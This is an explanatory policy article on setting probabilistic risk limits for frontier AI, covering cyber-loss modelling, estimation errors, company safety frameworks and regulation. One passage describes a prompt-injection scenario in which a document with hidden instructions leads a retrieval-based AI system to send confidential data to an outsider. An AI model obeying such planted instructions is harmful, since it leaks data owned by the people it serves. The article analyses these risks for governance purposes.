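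The probability that an attack succeeds is also a product, because the attacker has to complete a series of steps, such as getting into a network, running malicious software and spreading to other machines. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 kinds. Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 17% of the time. If AI raises each step to 80%, the total rises to 33%, so a modest improvement at every step nearly doubles the probability of success.

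Murray and colleagues estimated the losses without AI from police, industry and government data, most of it from before criminals made much use of AI. To estimate AI's effect, they used two standard tests of hacking skill, Cybench (40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). For selected tasks from these tests, experts estimated how each factor would change if criminals had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve the task.

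Collecting these estimates from experts is slow. For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, each expert had to give 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty, with a range and reasons for every estimate. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For the other eight types of attack they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and asked one human specialist to look for implausible answers.

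In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased expected losses, most of all for amateur phishing. Expected losses fell in the other two, which cover espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which lowers the average even if the attacks don't change.

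Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for the model for smaller firms. The simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they published so that experts could see where they disagree.

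Even with better numbers, these models couldn't show whether AI meets a limit on catastrophes, because they produce an average yearly loss. That average can be the same for frequent thefts as for a small chance of an enormous blackout. Murray and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest modelling extreme losses separately. The models also multiply a baseline frequency by an increase, so for attacks that nobody has attempted yet, where the baseline is zero, the result is zero however large the increase. Many of the feared routes to an AI catastrophe involve such attacks.

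### How errors multiply

Suppose each of the four numbers in the ransomware example could be up to three times too high or too low. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel. If they all go in the same direction, for example because an expert is generally too worried about AI, they multiply in full. For *n* factors that could each be wrong by a factor of *r*, the total could be wrong by about

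r^√n if the errors are unrelated, and rⁿ if they all go the same way

The first formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve when plotted in powers of ten, and that *r* marks the ends of a 90% range.

| Factors, each up to 3 times too high or low | Unrelated errors | Errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 times | 81 times |
| 10 | 32 times | 59,000 times |

Experts can overestimate a probability only up to 100%, but the number of attackers and the damage per attack have no fixed upper limit. Murray and colleagues found that their experts disagreed much more about those quantities than about probabilities. In their simulations, they draw all the factors from one expert at a time, so that a generally worried expert's high estimates aren't offset by a colleague's lower ones.

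Multiplying everyone's best guesses also underestimates the average loss, because the loss can be far above the best guess but never below zero. If the errors are independent and of the size assumed here, the average loss is 2.4 times the product of the best guesses with four factors and 9.3 times with ten.

Much smaller errors can move a capability threshold. In the ransomware example, medium skill adds $186 million a year and stays within the limit. If it increased each of the four numbers by 40% instead of 30%, it would add $284 million, and developers would already need safeguards at medium skill. The expected number of attackers, for instance, would be 140 instead of 130, and few experts would claim to know it that precisely.

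### Do steps give a higher or lower total?

Asking experts for the probability of each step can produce a very different overall estimate from asking about the whole event. The step-by-step estimate may be higher or lower, depending on whether the model contains steps that must all happen or alternative routes to the same harm.

When every step is necessary, asking about each one separately usually lowers the overall probability estimate, because people tend to overestimate the probability of a whole chain when they judge it at once. In a 1973 experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet had a 48% chance of winning, and the second had a 50% chance.

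Working through the steps corrects this mistake but can introduce another. Experts are often reluctant to call a step nearly certain. If ten steps each have a true probability of 95%, the whole chain has a probability of 60%, but an expert who says 85% for each step arrives at 20%. Experts also tend to overstate small probabilities, which makes the estimate too high when the steps are improbable. If three steps each have a true probability of 5% and an expert says 10% for each, the estimate for the chain is eight times too high.

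Estimating the probability of each route to a catastrophe separately usually raises the total. In a 1994 study by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, people estimated that 58% of deaths have natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. An expert who gives an AI catastrophe a 2% probability overall might give each of ten separate routes 1%, which combine to almost 10%.

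Murray and colleagues use one chain of necessary steps for each type of attack and don't model alternative paths, so their method will tend to give lower totals than asking experts directly for the overall probability. A regulator could ask the same experts for both kinds of estimate. If the two differed greatly, the estimate would be too sensitive to the method to compare with a limit, though the difference wouldn't show which answer was right.

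### Bands instead of exact probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes the method engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft and adapts it to AI systems in general. Assessors go through a catalogue of what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They work forwards from each item to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the abilities that could cause them. In one example, an attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions among the files an AI system consults. When the system retrieves the document to answer an ordinary question, it follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider.

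For each scenario, assessors choose a band of likelihood and one of six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would look more precise than it is. However, bands make it harder to tell whether a risk exceeds a limit. If one band ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and the limit was 1 in 30,000, a risk in that band could be above or below the limit. A regulator who accepted banded estimates would have to place the limit at the edge of a band.

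When assessors disagree, they review each other's reasons and choose the highest reasonable estimate to avoid understating the risk. This is sensible for a single judgement, but if they did it at each of five steps whose estimates are multiplied together, and the highest reasonable estimate was always twice the middle one, the result would be 32 times what the middle estimates would give. Wisakanto and colleagues also report risks by category because they think a single total for an AI system hides important differences. A regulator with one overall limit would have to add the categories up.

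The method is harder to apply to AI than to reactors because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and switches. An AI system may also fail in a way that isn't on the assessors' diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

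### Dividing the limit

A limit for society as a whole has to be divided into limits for each developer and each model. Suppose a government allows AI to pose a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction a year, and sets aside half of that risk for models it can't control, such as foreign ones. Five domestic developers share the rest equally. Each has four models, and each model poses four kinds of danger.

| Share of the limit | Yearly risk |
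|---|---|
| All AI | 1 in 10,000 |
| All five domestic developers | 1 in 20,000 |
| One developer | 1 in 100,000 |
| One model | 1 in 400,000 |
| One danger from one model | 1 in 1.6 million |

Experts who can't agree whether the total risk is above or below 1 in 10,000 are unlikely to be able to show that one danger from one model is below 1 in 1.6 million. But a regulator still has to divide the total limit, because models that each stay within it can together exceed it.

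Equal shares of the risk limit would favour small developers, while shares based on revenue or computing power would favour large ones. A government could also let developers trade their shares, as power companies trade permits for carbon emissions. Unlike emissions, however, this risk can't be measured directly, so a developer could free up part of its share for sale just by producing a lower estimate of its own risk.

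A model also poses a risk for as long as people use it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. If the company lets people download the model, it can't get the copies back, and the model uses up part of the company's share of the risk limit every year from then on. After five yearly releases of this kind, the combined risk from all five models would have to fit within the yearly share that the first model had to itself.

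Regulators also have to decide which harms count towards the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that a harm should count only if it would not have happened without the model. A regulator might also exclude indirect effects, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. American nuclear regulators consider people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk, but for AI the area may have to be the whole world.

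*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that limits on developers are most justified when a single event could cause large-scale harm and there is no downstream company to hold responsible. Some people object to any such limit, arguing that AI resembles electricity, whose suppliers aren't responsible for everything their customers do with it. The paper accepts this argument for many uses of AI.

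### When every developer measures itself against its rivals

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to existing risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating it in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means far more extra deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. The amount still depends on what the developer counts as existing risk.

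Suppose three companies each release four models a year, and a rule lets each new model add up to 0.02 percentage points to the yearly probability of a deadly epidemic, compared with the best model already available. If all 12 models add the full amount, the probability rises by 0.24 percentage points in a year, even though every company has followed the rule.

Several companies have written such comparisons into their safety frameworks, which describe how they manage severe risks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2, lets the company consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached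 the relevant capability level first, but promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The companies reasonably argue that keeping a new model off the market prevents little harm if criminals can already download an equally capable one. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. But this argument justifies one company's release at a particular moment, and doesn't show that the total risk is tolerable.

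A regulator could judge each developer by the risk its model adds to what is already available. If it also fixed a baseline date, it could use the total increase in risk since then to decide when the whole industry needs stricter rules.

### What companies have promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta scored 22% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, OpenAI scored 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

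None of the 12 companies sets a limit on how probable a harm of a given severity may be, though some do state a severity. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI uses more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. It calls its thresholds for misaligned AI exploratory and attaches no explicit criteria for acceptable risk to them.

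Companies are more willing to put numbers on abilities than on risk. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is reached when an advance comparable to the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Outsiders with the right data could check whether a model has reached this threshold. They still couldn't tell what probability of disaster OpenAI thinks the threshold corresponds to, or what probability the company would accept.

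Some developers have weakened their promises. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in much of its framework and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by AI research progressing at, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, but later removed the figure. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3 of its policy, released in February 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* contrasts Anthropic's lengthy explanation of its reasons with the unexplained changes at the other two companies.

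These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI also has a stake in the results, since it helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. It also developed the cyber models described above, so it favours numerical estimates. A company that declines to state a probability it can't estimate may be more honest than one that makes up a figure. But unless a company states how much risk it will tolerate, outsiders can't judge whether its safeguards meet its own standards.

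A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes risk tolerance. Companies could improve their governance by copying each other and older industries, but there is hardly anything to copy yet for risk tolerance.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a limit. Developers who sign its safety chapter must decide in advance which risks they will accept. For each risk, they normally define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and they may add estimates of the risk itself. They must include a safety margin and may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The code doesn't specify a probability, so each company writes and justifies its own criteria.

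Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can do it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission rejects some companies' justifications and accepts others, a limit could emerge case by case, much as British courts gradually defined "reasonably practicable".

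California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of sufficiently severe harm, again without giving a probability. Large developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what legally counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that promised to keep a risk below 1 in 100,000 would be much easier to fine than one that promised to act "as appropriate", so the law may discourage companies from setting numerical limits, which would make frameworks easier to check.

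### The incentive to report low estimates

If exceeding a limit delays a release, a developer has a reason to report a low risk estimate. In a model with five steps, reducing each probability by 37% lowers the overall estimate tenfold, and each reduction could pass for an honest difference of opinion. A developer could also halve the estimate by adding a step with a probability of 50% and leaving the others unchanged.

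*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that regulators either check the estimates themselves or require outside assessors. It also suggests having a different assessor estimate each step of a risk scenario. For a biological attack, one person might estimate the chance that terrorists obtain a pathogen and another the chance that they manage to release it. No assessor could then adjust an answer to bring the total below the limit. The drawback is that the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. Terrorists who have already produced a pathogen are more skilled than most, and the person estimating the chance of release needs to take that into account.

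Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a preset limit before certifying a system. None of the five industries they studied, which range from nuclear power to submarines, relies on probabilities alone for safety. A reactor, for example, must withstand certain accidents however unlikely they are. AI developers can hardly offer such guarantees, because nobody can work out from a model's design what it will do. An error in an estimated probability is therefore more dangerous for AI than for a reactor, which has other protections.

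### Who should set the limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* encourages companies to experiment with risk thresholds but describes regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set them. Touzet and colleagues leave the level of the threshold to democratic deliberation. In their UC Berkeley recommendations on intolerable risk, Raman, Madkour and colleagues want companies, governments and other affected groups to set the thresholds together. In practice, companies decide by themselves. Almost all of the 12 companies scored zero for seeking outside advice on how much risk to tolerate.

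Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, go further in a 2025 paper on military uses of AI. They argue that safety-critical and defence systems already have accepted risk thresholds, which societies developed from the nuclear age onwards. They say AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established methods and terms with vaguer ones, which they call "safety revisionism". They think talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks has helped to justify holding AI to lower standards than other dangerous technologies.

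Their argument is convincing where AI becomes part of a system that already has a risk limit. If a company puts a language model into the controls of a reactor or a weapon, the system should still have to meet that limit, even if the model scores well on a capability test. Capability thresholds could make it easier to accept a test score instead, because they let a developer call a model safe without showing how often it fails.

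Their argument is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because no component has failed and the model may have worked as its designers intended. Existing standards for reactors and aircraft set no limit on how much a product may help someone commit murder, so a regulator would have to create one.
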